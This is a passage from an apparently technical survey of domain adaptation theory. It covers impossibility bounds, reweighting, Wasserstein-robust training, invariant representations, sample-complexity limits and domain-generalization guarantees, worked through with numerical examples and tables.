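ERM suffices here. Its source error is at most λ plus a sampling term, so its target error is at most 2λ + D plus that term. The derivation does not assume covariate shift, and Ben-David and colleagues conclude that this assumption is redundant when the other two hold and cannot replace either of them if it fails.

The odd-and-even example shows that the bound can be exact. When the target labels are all 1, the model that always predicts 0 has a bound of 0 + 1/6 + 5/6 = 1, which is its true error. When the target labels are all 0, the joint error is 0 and the bound for any model without source errors is 1/6, which is the true error of a threshold between 0 and ξ.

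Nobody can compute λ without target labels, and most later bounds have the same problem. In their survey, Redko and colleagues list 24 groups of adaptation bounds and mark 16 as containing a term that cannot be estimated, including all four groups that use a form of the Wasserstein distance.

### Reweighting can succeed or fail completely

Unlabelled target inputs might still help during training. Under covariate shift, a natural idea is to give more weight to source examples that resemble the target and then run ERM on the weighted sample. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh proposed a version in 2009 that chooses the weights to minimise the discrepancy. Ben-David and colleagues tested the idea in their Examples 7 and 8, which they constructed for this purpose.

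In both, the source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. The paper doesn't specify the interval widths. The target inputs are spread evenly between 0.9 and 1. Plain ERM on a large source sample puts the threshold near 0.7, where the source error is about 10%, compared with 20% for a threshold at 1, so it predicts 0 on the whole target. Reweighting puts nearly all the weight on source examples between 0.9 and 1, which have label 1, so it predicts 1 on the target.

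Reweighting lowers the target error from 100% to almost 0 in Example 7, where the target labels are all 1, but raises it from almost 0 to 100% in Example 8, where they are all 0. Both examples have the same source data and target inputs, so the developer cannot tell which case applies.

A developer who is sure of covariate shift can dismiss Example 8, because it gives inputs between 0.9 and 1 one label in the source and the opposite label in the target. The construction behind Theorem 1 can't be dismissed this way, because it puts the source and target mass in that interval on separate points. Covariate shift then holds for both labellings, and reweighting again gets one target entirely right and the other entirely wrong.

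### The example through a Wasserstein ball

Unlike the discrepancy, a transport distance between the marginal distributions does not depend on the hypothesis class, but it also misses differences in the labels. In the odd-and-even example, the optimal transport plan moves every source point one step to the left, so the marginals are ξ apart. If the target labels are all 0, this plan also produces the target's joint distribution. If they are all 1, all the mass must also change its label, at a transport cost of κ. With κ = 1, the two possible targets compare as follows.

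| | Target labels all 0 | Target labels all 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Joint error λ | 0 | 0.83 |
| Wasserstein distance, inputs only | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| Wasserstein distance, inputs and labels | 0.087 | 1.087 |
| Error of the model that always predicts 0 | 0% | 100% |

Suppose a developer sets the radius ρ to ξ, the measured distance between the source and target inputs. Robust training then selects the model that always predicts 0. Moving an input doesn't change this model's prediction, so the adversary can create errors only by changing labels, which adds κ per unit of mass to the transport distance. No model can raise the distance needed to create an error above κ. A radius of 0.087 lets the adversary relabel 8.7% of the mass, so the certified error is about 8.7%. The true target error is either 0% or 100%, and if it is 100%, the target distribution lies far outside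 the ball.

A radius of 1.087 would cover both targets. It would also let the adversary relabel every point the model gets right, since this moves the distribution a distance of at most 1, so the certified error would be 100% for every model. The bound is this loose partly because the ball also contains distributions other than the two targets. An uncertainty set containing only the two targets would certify an error of 50% for a model that predicts 1 on three of the six target points, because that model's error is exactly 50% on both. By the argument of Theorem 2, no bound that is valid for both targets can be lower.

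Raising the label cost κ lowers the certified error without reducing the risk. With κ = ∞, the adversary cannot change any labels, and the model that always predicts 0 has a certified error of 0% at every radius. But the target with label 1 satisfies covariate shift just as well as the target with label 0. The infinite label cost excludes the target with label 1 only because the overall share of each label has changed.

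The same difficulty arises for any source and any model. With a finite κ, the distance between the joint distributions is at least the distance between the marginals and at most that distance plus κ. Without other information, unlabelled inputs cannot narrow this range. One target compatible with those inputs gives every input a label the model does not predict. Any ball that contains all the compatible targets includes this one, so it can only guarantee that the error is at most 100%. A radius that gives a better bound therefore depends on an assumption about the unseen labels, even if the developer chose it by measuring inputs.

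### Measuring the error of a fixed model is no easier

The 2010 theorems concern learning a good model, but a developer may only want to know the error rate of an existing one. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that estimating this error rate is just as hard in general. Given complete knowledge of the source distribution and of the target inputs, the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is determined if and only if the target's label probabilities are also determined.

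If the label probabilities are known, the error can be computed. Conversely, suppose two sets of label probabilities both fit everything that is known but differ on 20% of the target's X-rays, where one gives a 90% chance of pneumonia and the other 30%. A classifier that predicts "healthy" on those X-rays has an error there of either 90% or 30%, which changes its overall error by 12 percentage points. Both values fit the same data, so no method can recover the right one. The result is about all classifiers taken together, and the error of a particular classifier can still be determined. For example, the classifier that predicts 1 on three of the six even points has an error of 50% whichever labels are true.

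Unlabelled target data may not show whether a model's error has risen or fallen, even when the developer knows a good deal about the shift. Garg and colleagues consider a developer who is sure that the shift is either a covariate shift or a label shift, in which the share of each label changes but the distribution of inputs for a given label does not. Suppose half the source patients are ill. Scans look cloudy for 70% of the ill and 10% of the healthy, and the model predicts "ill" for cloudy scans, so its source error is 20%. At the new hospital, 64% of scans are cloudy, up from 40%. If this is a label shift, 90% of the patients there are ill, and the model's error rises to 28%. If it is a covariate shift, a cloudy scan is as likely to mean illness as before, and the error falls to 17%.

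Garg and colleagues give a version of this example with two bell curves and state that the two answers differ for every classifier. That is slightly too strong, because a sign error in their derivation led them to miss some exceptions. The two answers are the same if the source labels are balanced and the classifier splits the curves at their midpoint.

Either assumption alone would make a guarantee possible, though covariate shift also requires that the source cover all the target's inputs. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) gives conditions that allow a broader family of shifts and still determine the target distribution. Such results all restrict what may change. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that research on estimating performance without labels has so far mostly relied on strong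 assumptions about where the change originates.

Predicting a set of plausible labels instead of a single label does not avoid the problem either. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, study models whose sets must include the true label for, say, 90% of the cases in each class. Returning every label always meets this requirement, but it is as useless as a guarantee that the error is at most 100%. They compare two targets with identical inputs. In the first, a disease occurs only among scans where the model assigns it a high probability, while in the second it also occurs among scans where the model assigns it a low probability. Without target labels, a rule cannot distinguish the two, so it must add the disease to many of the sets for low-probability scans, even though the first target doesn't require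 this. More unlabelled scans do not help, because the inputs are the same in both targets.

### Inputs that the source does not cover

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs that can occur under it. In the odd-and-even example, the two supports have no point in common, so covariate shift can hold whatever the target labels are. When the supports partly overlap, the target error is only partly determined. Suppose covariate shift holds and 20% of the target lies outside the source's support. Reweighting the source can give the model's error on the other 80%. If that error is 5%, the total target error is between 4% and 24%, and the unlabelled data cannot narrow that range.

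*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives an example with much simpler labels. The inputs are points in a square, and the true label is 1 in the upper half and 0 in the lower half. The source covers only the upper left and lower right quarters, and the target covers the other two. Every upper point in the source is on the left and every lower point is on the right, so predicting 1 in the upper half and predicting 1 in the left half both make no errors there. On the target, the first rule still makes no errors, but the second is wrong on every point.

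This example shows a problem with a popular family of methods that look for a representation of the inputs with the same distribution in source and target. Both the vertical and the horizontal coordinate meet this condition, and each allows a perfect source fit, so the training objective reaches its best possible value with either one. Johansson and colleagues point out that the example even satisfies the strong assumption that some representation has the same distribution in both domains and predicts every label correctly. However, the assumption does not identify which representation that is.

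Requiring the source to cover every target input rules out these examples in principle, and with unlimited data it makes the target error computable under covariate shift. The requirement helps less when the sample size is fixed. Ben-David and colleagues note that their constructions still work if the source gives a tiny probability to the target's points. If the source gives those points a total probability of one in a million, a source sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of containing any of them. A much larger sample would determine the labels, but the probability can always be made smaller, so no fixed sample size is enough for all pairs of domains.

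Covariate shift is also a weaker assumption than it seems when inputs never repeat. No two chest X-rays are identical pixel for pixel, so any labels for the source and target images are consistent with covariate shift. For real images, the assumption has consequences only when combined with another, such as that similar images tend to have similar labels.

### Are the constructions too contrived to matter?

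A common objection is that real labels are not chosen to make a model fail. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) write in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* that "the true labeling function is never worst-case", since otherwise models would have an accuracy of exactly 0% on new domains. They propose to consider mainly simple labelling functions that fit the source data. If all of these imply a low target error, a low error is more likely than a very complicated true labelling function.

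To compute their bound, one trains a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. The critic stands in for the true labels. The bound is the model's source error, plus the critic's disagreement with the model on the target, minus their disagreement on the source, plus a sampling term. It is valid if replacing the critic with the true labels would not increase the difference between the target and source disagreements. For the model that always predicts 0 on the odd and even points, the best threshold critic gives a bound of 1/6. This holds if the target labels are 0, but if they are 1, the model's target error is 1. There is good reason to think the second labelling implausible, since it switches between 0 and 1 eleven times along the line.

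Rosenfeld and Garg tested the assumption on 11 image datasets. For models trained without domain-adversarial methods, which push source and target features to look alike, the main version of the bound held on 98.9% of shifts. Four existing methods for predicting accuracy from unlabelled data, including one by Garg and colleagues, gave an error estimate at least as high as the true error on at most 30% of these shifts, though they are designed to estimate accuracy, not to give an upper limit on error. For domain-adversarial models, the bound held on only 75% of shifts. Rosenfeld and Garg had expected trouble there because such training leaves little difference between source and target features for the critic to use.

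More recently, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that the surrogate loss used to train the critic can be fully optimised without maximising the difference in disagreement, so the bound may be too low. Their replacement loss gave a larger difference in almost 80% of the scenarios tested and was much more robust on target data chosen to be difficult. A better critic makes the bound safer, but the bound still assumes that the true labels produce no larger a difference than the critic does.

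Simplicity is a good answer to the alternating labels, but it doesn't help with the square, where "upper" and "left" are equally simple. If a model uses the wrong rule, a linear critic would find the other one, and the bound would correctly be 100%. The two cases are mirror images, so the bound would also be 100% for a model that uses the right rule. Labels can also reverse without an adversary, as they did for the online retailer described earlier after a promotion.

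The impossibility proofs do not require an adversary either. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the even points have label 0 or label 1. Every learner has an average target error of 50%, since its errors on the two targets sum to 1. The objection is strongest when one of the two labellings is very unlikely.

Dong and colleagues, who average over problems in this way, also show that the distance between source and target inputs can have little to do with how hard the problem is. In one of their examples, the inputs lie on a circle, and a straight line through the centre separates the labels. The source covers a quarter of the circle. If the target is the opposite quarter, the source labels determine all the target labels, because a line through the centre gives opposite points opposite labels. If the target is a neighbouring quarter and the source contains only one label, the boundary may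 run anywhere through the target, and the best learner has an expected error of 25% even with unlimited data. The Wasserstein distance between source and target inputs is larger for the opposite quarter, even though that case is easier.

These averages depend on a probability distribution over the possible problems, which Dong and colleagues assume the learner knows. Source data and unlabelled target inputs cannot test the relative probabilities it assigns to labellings that fit them equally well. Justifying those probabilities requires something else, such as knowledge of how the labels arise or labelled data from earlier shifts of the same kind. Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that when researchers in their own field use an estimator because it worked on past benchmarks, they implicitly assume that whatever made it work there will also hold for the next shift.

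## Which limits remain when the domains are assumed to be related?

Ben-David and colleagues construct source and target domains with almost entirely separate inputs, so the source labels do not determine the target labels. Developers often have reason to think their domains are more closely related. They may believe that one labelling rule fits both hospitals, that the source contains every kind of scan the target can produce, or that the new hospital comes from the same population of hospitals as the training data. Each of these assumptions helps but still leaves some error or need for data that no algorithm can avoid.

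### Making the domains look alike

In domain-adversarial training, an encoder g turns each input x into a representation g(x), and a predictor h labels the representation. Training reduces both the source error and a distance between the source and target distributions of g(x). The usual justification is the earlier bound R(h, T) ≤ R(h, S) + D + λ, because training reduces its first two terms, but the encoder also affects λ.

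*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which alignment raises λ from 0 to 1. The source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −½. The target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1½. Predicting 1 between −½ and 1½ makes no errors on either domain. An encoder that adds 1 to every negative input and subtracts 1 from every positive one spreads both domains evenly between 0 and 1, so any distance between them is zero. But label 1 now belongs to the upper half in the source and to the lower half in the target. Any predictor that uses the encoded inputs is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other at every point, so its source and target errors sum to 1, and a predictor with no source errors gets the whole target wrong.

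Half the inputs have label 1 in both of these domains. If the label shares differ, perfect alignment forces errors whatever the encoder does. Zhao and colleagues prove that

source error + target error ≥ ½ · (d_JS(labels) − d_JS(representations))²,

provided the difference in brackets is not negative. Here d_JS is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the number of bits that one draw reveals about which of two equally likely distributions it came from. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The first d_JS compares the label shares of the two domains, and the second compares their representations.

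The proof goes from the true source labels to the predicted source labels, then to the predicted target labels, and finally to the true target labels. Within a domain, the true and predicted label distributions are at most the square root of the error apart. Applying h to the representations can't make the domains easier to tell apart, so the middle step is at most d_JS(representations). Adding the three steps gives

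d_JS(labels) ≤ √(source error) + d_JS(representations) + √(target error),

and the bound follows because (√a + √b)² is at most 2(a + b).

Suppose 50% of source examples and 90% of target examples are positive, and the alignment is perfect. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the label distributions is about 0.147, so the source and target errors must sum to at least 0.073. A simpler argument gives a much higher lower bound. Under perfect alignment, the model predicts "positive" with the same frequency p in both domains. Its source error is at least |p − 0.5| and its target error at least |0.9 − p|, so they sum to at least 0.4. If the model makes no source errors, then p = 0.5 and the target error is at least 40%. Wu, Winston and colleagues (2019) state this last result for any two label shares in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*.

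With perfect alignment, the simpler bound is always at least twice the divergence bound, because the divergence between two label distributions never exceeds the difference in shares. With imperfect alignment, the divergence bound can be better. Suppose label 1 never occurs in the source and has a share of 10% in the target, and the representation takes two values, split 50–50 in the source and 60–40 in the target. The predicted shares can then differ by the required ten percentage points, so the simpler bound is 0, while the divergence bound is about 0.01. Both bounds can also be 0 when the errors are large, as in the interval example, where the errors sum to 1. Zhao and colleagues point this out for their bound.

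The forced error can be large in practice. Pneumonia appears in 1.2% of scans from the National Institutes of Health and 34.2% of scans from Mount Sinai, so a perfectly aligned model's errors on the two domains sum to at least 33%. Calling every scan healthy gives a sum of 35.4%. Using a separate encoder for each domain doesn't help, because the argument depends only on the distributions of the representations.

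### Why a Wasserstein distance does not help

Some methods align the two domains' representations by minimising a Wasserstein distance between their distributions. When this distance is zero, the distributions are identical, so the model again predicts "positive" equally often in both domains.

The distance may also be small without being zero. Suppose the predictor outputs a score between 0 and 1 with Lipschitz constant L. Its average score then differs by at most L·W₁ between the domains, so with label shares of 50% and 90%, the average gaps between score and label in the two domains sum to at least 0.4 − L·W₁. If L = 2 and W₁ = 0.05, the sum is at least 0.3. A steeper predictor can avoid this bound, but a small distance means very little without a limit on the slope, because dividing every representation by 1,000 also divides the distance by 1,000, and a predictor 1,000 times as steep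 then gives the same outputs.

A distance between joint distributions reflects the disagreement that alignment hides. In the interval example, this distance is ½ if labels may not change, because all the mass must move half a unit. But computing this distance, too, requires the target labels.

### Covering the target instead of matching it

Johansson and colleagues trace part of the problem to encoders that merge different inputs. Suppose an encoder gives the same representation to two kinds of scan, one always from ill patients and the other always from healthy ones. If ill patients account for 90% of these scans at the source hospital and 10% at the target hospital, the probability of illness given the representation falls from 90% to 10%. Each scan keeps its label, so covariate shift holds for the inputs but fails for the representations. An invertible encoder avoids this because it merges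 nothing, but it can't create overlap between domains that had none.

They propose a bound on the target risk with three terms. The first is the source loss, reweighted towards the target wherever the source density is above a threshold. The second covers the region where the source density is below the threshold, and is the largest possible loss multiplied by the target's excess mass over the source there. The third is the extra loss on the target from information the encoder discarded, and it depends on target labels. If the domains do not overlap at all, the bound is vacuous.

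The coverage term can rank problems differently from an ordinary distance. Johansson and colleagues compare two problems. In the first, the source covers every target input, though with different frequencies. In the second, part of the target has no source data. Only the first can be solved from the data under covariate shift, but the maximum mean discrepancy, a common distance for aligning representations, is smaller in the second. Their coverage term is 0 in the first and 0.33 in the second. In a 2019 experiment, they kept all ten handwritten digits in the source and removed more and more of them from the target. The source still covered the target, so ordinary training should have been enough, but domain-adversarial models did steadily worse as the label proportions in the two domains diverged.

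Wu and colleagues therefore relax the alignment. They ask only that no representation be more than 1 + β times as likely in the target as in the source. Their analysis then gives

target error ≤ (1 + β) · source error + disagreement,

where the disagreement is the average difference, over the target, between the two domains' label probabilities given the representation.

When 50% of the source and 90% of the target are positive, the smallest factor 1 + β that allows a perfect classifier on both domains is 1.8, because the region where that classifier predicts "positive" contains 1.8 times as large a share of the target as of the source. The factor depends on the direction of transfer. It is about 1.5 from Mount Sinai to the National Institutes of Health but 28.5 in the other direction, so there a source error of 1% allows a target error of 28.5% even if the disagreement is zero.

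Relaxed alignment removes the error that unequal label shares make unavoidable, but the dependence on unseen labels remains. The interval example meets the relaxed condition with β = 0, yet the disagreement there is 1.

### Overlap helps only when inputs repeat

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) notes that guarantees of consistent adaptation under covariate shift require either overlap between the domains or a known form for the labelling function. Consistency describes behaviour with unlimited data. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) examines how much data adaptation takes in practice, and finds the amount discouragingly large even under very favourable conditions.

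*Learning with non-Standard Supervision* (Urner, 2013) gives the full theorem. It assumes covariate shift and that the source gives every input at least half the probability that the target gives it. The learner also knows that all target inputs have the same label, so one labelled target example would be enough to determine that label. But the learner has only labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs.

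The hard case uses a finite set of N inputs. The source is uniform over all of them, and the target is uniform over an unknown half. All inputs in that half have one label, and the rest have the opposite label. The source sample therefore contains both labels, with no pattern that would help predict the label of a new input. The learner can find out the target's label only if some input appears in both samples. As in the birthday problem, two samples of equal size are likely to share an input once each has around √N examples.

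Urner proves that if the two samples together have fewer than about 0.83·√N examples, where N is the number of possible inputs, no learner can reach an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ when ε + δ is at most ¼. This threshold is about 830 examples for a million possible inputs and about 10^118 for black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels. In ordinary learning, the sample size needed for a class of two constant predictors doesn't depend on N.

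Most of the examples needed for a match can be unlabelled. In the hard case, the expected number of matches is the product of the two sample sizes divided by N, the number of inputs. With a million inputs, 400 labelled source examples and 400 unlabelled target inputs give 0.16 expected matches, so the learner usually has to guess. Ten labelled source examples and a million unlabelled target inputs give at least one match with probability above 99%.

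Urner gives an algorithm that works this way for any class with a finite VC dimension that contains a perfect predictor for the target. It discards every source example whose input does not appear in the target sample, then runs ERM on the rest. The number of labels it needs depends on the VC dimension and on how well the source covers the target, but not on N, the number of possible inputs. The guarantee requires (2N/ε)·ln(3N/δ) unlabelled target inputs, or about 360 million when N is one million, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. If the number of labels stays fixed, the number of unlabelled inputs must grow roughly in proportion to N, because otherwise the expected number of matches in the hard case goes to zero.

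Assuming that similar inputs have similar labels helps only in low dimensions. If inputs lie in a d-dimensional unit cube and the labelling function has Lipschitz constant L, Urner's lower bound holds with (L + 1)^d in place of N. With L = 3 and d = 20, the learner needs at least 870,000 examples. A matching algorithm can compare small boxes instead of single inputs if no input lies within some margin of the boundary between the labels. For a margin of 0.1 and the same ε and δ, its guarantee requires about 38,000 unlabelled target inputs in two dimensions and about 8 × 10^17 in ten.

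The hard case is possible because only the target is known to follow a simple rule. If a class of limited richness also contains a perfect predictor for the source, ERM can find a predictor with low source error. Its target error is at most twice its source error, because no input is more than twice as likely in the target as in the source. The learner could also succeed if it knew the ratio of target to source probability at each input. In the hard case, this ratio is 2 on the target's half of the inputs and 0 elsewhere, so any source example with ratio 2 would reveal the target's label. Reweighting methods must estimate these ratios from samples, so the lower bound applies to them too.

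A Wasserstein ball can't identify the target's label either. If the label cost is finite, any ball large enough to contain the target gives both constant predictors a certified error of 100%, as in the odd-and-even example, even though one of them makes no errors on the target.

### How many training domains does a learner need?

Collecting data from many hospitals makes it possible to assume that the next hospital is a random draw from the same population. Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, prove a lower bound for this setting. The learner sees E training domains and has unlimited data from each. All domains share m possible inputs, and the hypothesis class has a VC dimension V with E ≥ V ≥ m and contains the best possible classifier for the mixture of all domains. A parameter h between 0 and 1 describes how far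 the domains agree, with the more common label of an input holding in at least a share (1 + h)/2 of them. For every learner, some population of domains then makes the expected excess error over that best classifier at least

c · min{ (m − 1)/(E·h), √((m − 1)/E) },

where c is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The excess is an average over domains. To bring it down to ε, the number of domains has to grow like m/ε when the domains mostly agree and like m/ε² when they barely do.

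The proof builds on a classical bound for learning from individual examples, because a whole domain may provide no more information than one example. Suppose there are 100 kinds of scan and each hospital sees almost only one kind, which it labels by its own convention. For each kind, 60% of hospitals use one label and 40% use the other, so h = 0.2. Even a million scans from one hospital reveal only one convention. Finding the majority convention for a kind takes on the order of 1/h² = 25 hospitals, or about 2,500 for all 100 kinds.

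More training domains do help under the same random-draw assumption. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) bounds the average risk on unseen domains by the training loss plus terms for the richness of the model class and sampling error. The sampling terms shrink as the numbers of domains and examples per domain grow. The bound has one more richness term than ordinary bounds, which suggests using simpler models for unseen domains than for familiar ones.

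### Does a shortage of domains explain why ERM is hard to beat?

Wang and colleagues offer their theorem as an explanation for a well-known benchmark result, discussed later, in which methods designed for unseen domains barely improved on ERM. The datasets in that benchmark have at most six domains. The paper states that the theorem "predicts the failures of future algorithms on these datasets".

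The main difficulty with this explanation is that the bound applies equally to ERM and to every specialised method. A shared minimum error in the worst case doesn't imply that all methods perform equally well on a particular benchmark, where one might come much closer to that minimum than another. The condition E ≥ V is a lesser difficulty. Six domains are far fewer than the VC dimension of a neural network, but having fewer domains can't make the worst case easier, so the bound for E = V also applies to smaller E. When m is close to V, that bound is roughly c.

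If a shortage of domains limits the specialised methods, they should start to outperform ERM as domains are added. Wang and colleagues ran an experiment that can test this, using coloured handwritten digits for which the link between colour and label varies from domain to domain. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. GroupDRO minimises the worst loss over the training domains, and IRM looks for a representation on which the same classifier is best in every domain. MLDG, CORAL and Mixup are other methods designed for shifts between domains.

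| Method | 4 domains | 30 domains | 192 domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| MLDG | 67.4 | 73.9 | 74.6 |
| GroupDRO | 67.1 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| CORAL | 65.9 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| Mixup | 60.8 | 73.0 | 74.2 |
| IRM | 55.0 | 71.1 | 72.9 |

All the methods improve with more domains, but none gets far ahead of ERM. The best specialised method beats ERM by 0.5 points with 4 domains and by 0.2 points with 192.

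The experiment also leaves little room for specialised methods to beat ERM. A quarter of the labels are flipped at random and colour carries no information in the test domain, so no classifier can have an expected accuracy above 75%. The training domains are drawn evenly from all strengths of the colour–label link, and the test domain is exactly in the middle of that range. Pooling many domains therefore cancels the link almost completely, and ERM learns to ignore colour without any special technique. A flip probability sets the link in each domain, and its average over the training domains is typically about 0.14 from the middle with 4 domains and about 0.02 with 192. This explains much of the improvement without a minimax theorem. The results support the advice to collect more domains, but not the claim that specialised methods fail to beat ERM because there are too few domains.

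The choice of measure may matter more. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, count the domains on which a model's error exceeds a threshold τ, instead of averaging the error over domains. They compare two predictors. The first has an error of 30% on every domain, and the second has no errors on half the domains and 50% on the other half. ERM picks the second because its average error is lower (25%). If τ is 30%, that predictor fails on half of all domains, and more training domains will not change ERM's choice. Minimising the largest error over the training domains picks the first predictor, which would score lower on a benchmark that reports average accuracy.

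Dwork and colleagues assume only that some predictor in the class has an error of at most τ − α on every domain, for some margin α. The number of training domains needed depends on the domain shattering dimension, d. This is the size of the largest set of domains such that, for every subset, some predictor in the class has an error below τ − α on the subset and above τ on the rest. With n training domains, minimising the largest error gives a model that fails on roughly d/n of new domains, up to logarithmic factors. If d = 10, a failure rate of at most 5% of hospitals requires roughly 200 training hospitals, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

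They also prove a nearly matching lower bound, for a slightly larger family of domains and a somewhat stricter threshold. The proof puts most of the probability on one uninformative domain and spreads the rest over d rare ones. Each rare domain has two possible versions, and no predictor does well on both, so a learner that has not seen a rare domain has to guess which version is real. The dimension d is at most on the order of the VC dimension times log(1/α). It can be much smaller, and it is 1 if all the domains are sufficiently similar in how the class performs on them.

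These guarantees apply to a hospital drawn at random and allow failure on a small share of hospitals, without identifying which ones. A rural clinic that differs from the typical hospital may well be in that share. *Rural Readiness* (2026) studies the harder case in which an adversary chooses the target domain. It proves lower bounds on the total number of source examples needed that hold even if a classifier that fits all the source domains also fits the target.

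## How much error is unavoidable when the target lies within a known Wasserstein distance?

Suppose a developer knows the source distribution exactly and knows that the target lies within a Wasserstein distance ρ of it. The lowest target risk that any single model can guarantee is then the smallest worst-case risk over all distributions within that distance, and robust training achieves it by definition. That risk may be high because some of these distributions are hard for every model, so a developer may care more about the excess loss relative to the best model for the target. Robust training does not minimise the largest excess loss over these distributions, and ERM generally doesn't either.

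### Upper bounds for three methods

Li and colleagues bound the excess on one given target instead of the worst one in the ball. Like Lee and Raginsky, they assume a bounded space, losses between 0 and M, and a Lipschitz constant of at most L for every model. Write R*(S) and R*(T) for the smallest source and target risks in the class, and K again for its richness. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess of ERM is at most

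L·W₁(S, T) + [R*(S) − R*(T)] + 24K/√n + 2M·√(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

The proof starts from the source risk of ERM, which is at most R*(S) plus the sampling terms. Moving to the target adds at most L·W₁(S, T), so subtracting R*(T) bounds the excess risk on the target by [R*(S) − R*(T)] + L·W₁(S, T) plus the sampling terms. The bracket is negative when the target is harder than the source. It is never above L·W₁(S, T), because the target's best model has a source risk at most L·W₁(S, T) above its target risk. The excess risk of ERM is therefore at most 2L·W₁(S, T) plus the sampling terms, the same guarantee that Lee and Raginsky's theorem gave for robust training.

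For robust training with radius ρ, the bound has three terms besides the sampling error:

L·(distance from T to the ball around S) + Λ + [R*(S) − R*(T)].

The distance in the first term is the part of the shift that the ball doesn't cover, so it is zero once the ball contains the target. Λ is the penalty for robustness. It is the difference between the worst-case risk and the source risk of h_S, the best model on the source, so it grows with ρ. The bracket is again the gap between the domains' best losses.

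A ball of radius ρ lowers the shift term by at most Lρ and adds Λ. The robust bound is better than the ERM bound only if Λ plus any increase in the sampling terms is less than Lρ. If ρ is larger than the actual shift, Λ has to be below L·W₁(S, T). The robust bound can be better when h_S is much less steep than the steepest model in the class. If L is 10, h_S has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the shift and the radius are both 0.1, then the shift term for ERM is 1 while Λ is at most 0.1.

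However, this comparison overstates the advantage of robust training. With unlimited data and a single best source model, ERM returns h_S. If the target is in the ball, the target risk of h_S is at most R*(S) + Λ by the definition of Λ, so ERM satisfies the robust bound too. If the target is outside the ball, both models' bounds grow by L times the distance to it. The ERM bound is larger only because it uses the steepest slope in the class instead of the slope of h_S.

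Robust training has an advantage that the bound doesn't reflect. If the target is in the ball, the robust model's target risk is at most the smallest worst-case risk in the class, but Li and colleagues use only the worst-case risk of h_S in their bound. Suppose the source has all its mass at 0, the radius is 0.05, and the class has two models, a steep one with loss 10|z| and a flat one with loss 0.1 everywhere. ERM picks the steep model, which has no source loss but a worst-case loss of 0.5. Robust training picks the flat model, which guarantees a target risk of at most 0.1. For a target at distance 0.05, both bounds above allow a target risk of 0.5.

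Li and colleagues also analyse robust satisficing, which Long and colleagues proposed in 2023. Here the developer chooses a tolerance t instead of a radius. The method looks for the model with the smallest number k such that

R(h, Q) ≤ (smallest training loss) + t + k·W₁(Q, P̂) for every distribution Q.

The model's loss on the training data may be up to t higher so that its loss rises more slowly as the data shift. Its excess is at most k·W₁(S, T) + t, plus the same gap between the domains and some sampling terms. Since k is never above L, the shift term is no larger than for ERM, but the sampling terms are larger. If K, L, M and the diameter of the space are all 1 and δ = 0.05, the sampling terms total about 0.10 for a million examples, compared with 0.03 for ERM.

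### An example with a single data point

Li and colleagues illustrate the bounds with a model that is a single number x between 0 and 1, whose loss on a data point z is |1 − xz|. The source has all its mass at z = 1 and the target at z = a, so the shift is |a − 1|. The largest Lipschitz constant is 1, and there is no sampling error.

ERM picks x = 1, which has zero source loss and a target loss of |a − 1|, so the ERM bound holds with equality. Li and colleagues show that equality holds for every target distribution, not only for single points.

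For a radius ρ below 1, robust training also picks x = 1. The worst-case shift moves the mass towards 0, which gives model x a loss of 1 − x + ρx, and this is smallest at x = 1. The robust bound replaces the |a − 1| in the ERM bound with max(|a − 1|, ρ), so it is never smaller here, and it is larger whenever the shift |a − 1| is less than ρ.

Robust satisficing with a tolerance t below 1 picks x = 1 − t. This lowers k from 1 to 1 − t and changes the bound from |a − 1| to (1 − t)·|a − 1| + t, which is smaller only when the shift |a − 1| is larger than 1. The table gives the excess loss, with the bound in brackets, for a radius of 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.2.

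| Target at a | Smallest possible loss | ERM (x = 1) | Robust training (x = 1) | Robust satisficing (x = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0.1 (0.1) |
| 1 | 0 | 0 (0) | 0 (0.5) | 0.2 (0.2) |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 (0.5) | 0.5 (0.5) | 0.2 (0.6) |
| 3 | 0 | 2 (2) | 2 (2) | 1.4 (1.8) |

The equality for ERM shows that nobody can improve the analysis of ERM in this example, but it is not a lower bound for other methods. Suppose the developer knows that the target is a single point within 0.5 of the source. ERM and robust training then have an excess of up to 0.5, while x = 0.8 has at most 0.2. No choice of x does better, because the excess is 1 − x at a = 1 and at least 1.5x − 1 at a = 1.5, and these can't both be below 0.2. Choosing x at random doesn't help either, since the loss is convex in x. The unavoidable excess is therefore 0.2, less than half of what the ERM bound allows.

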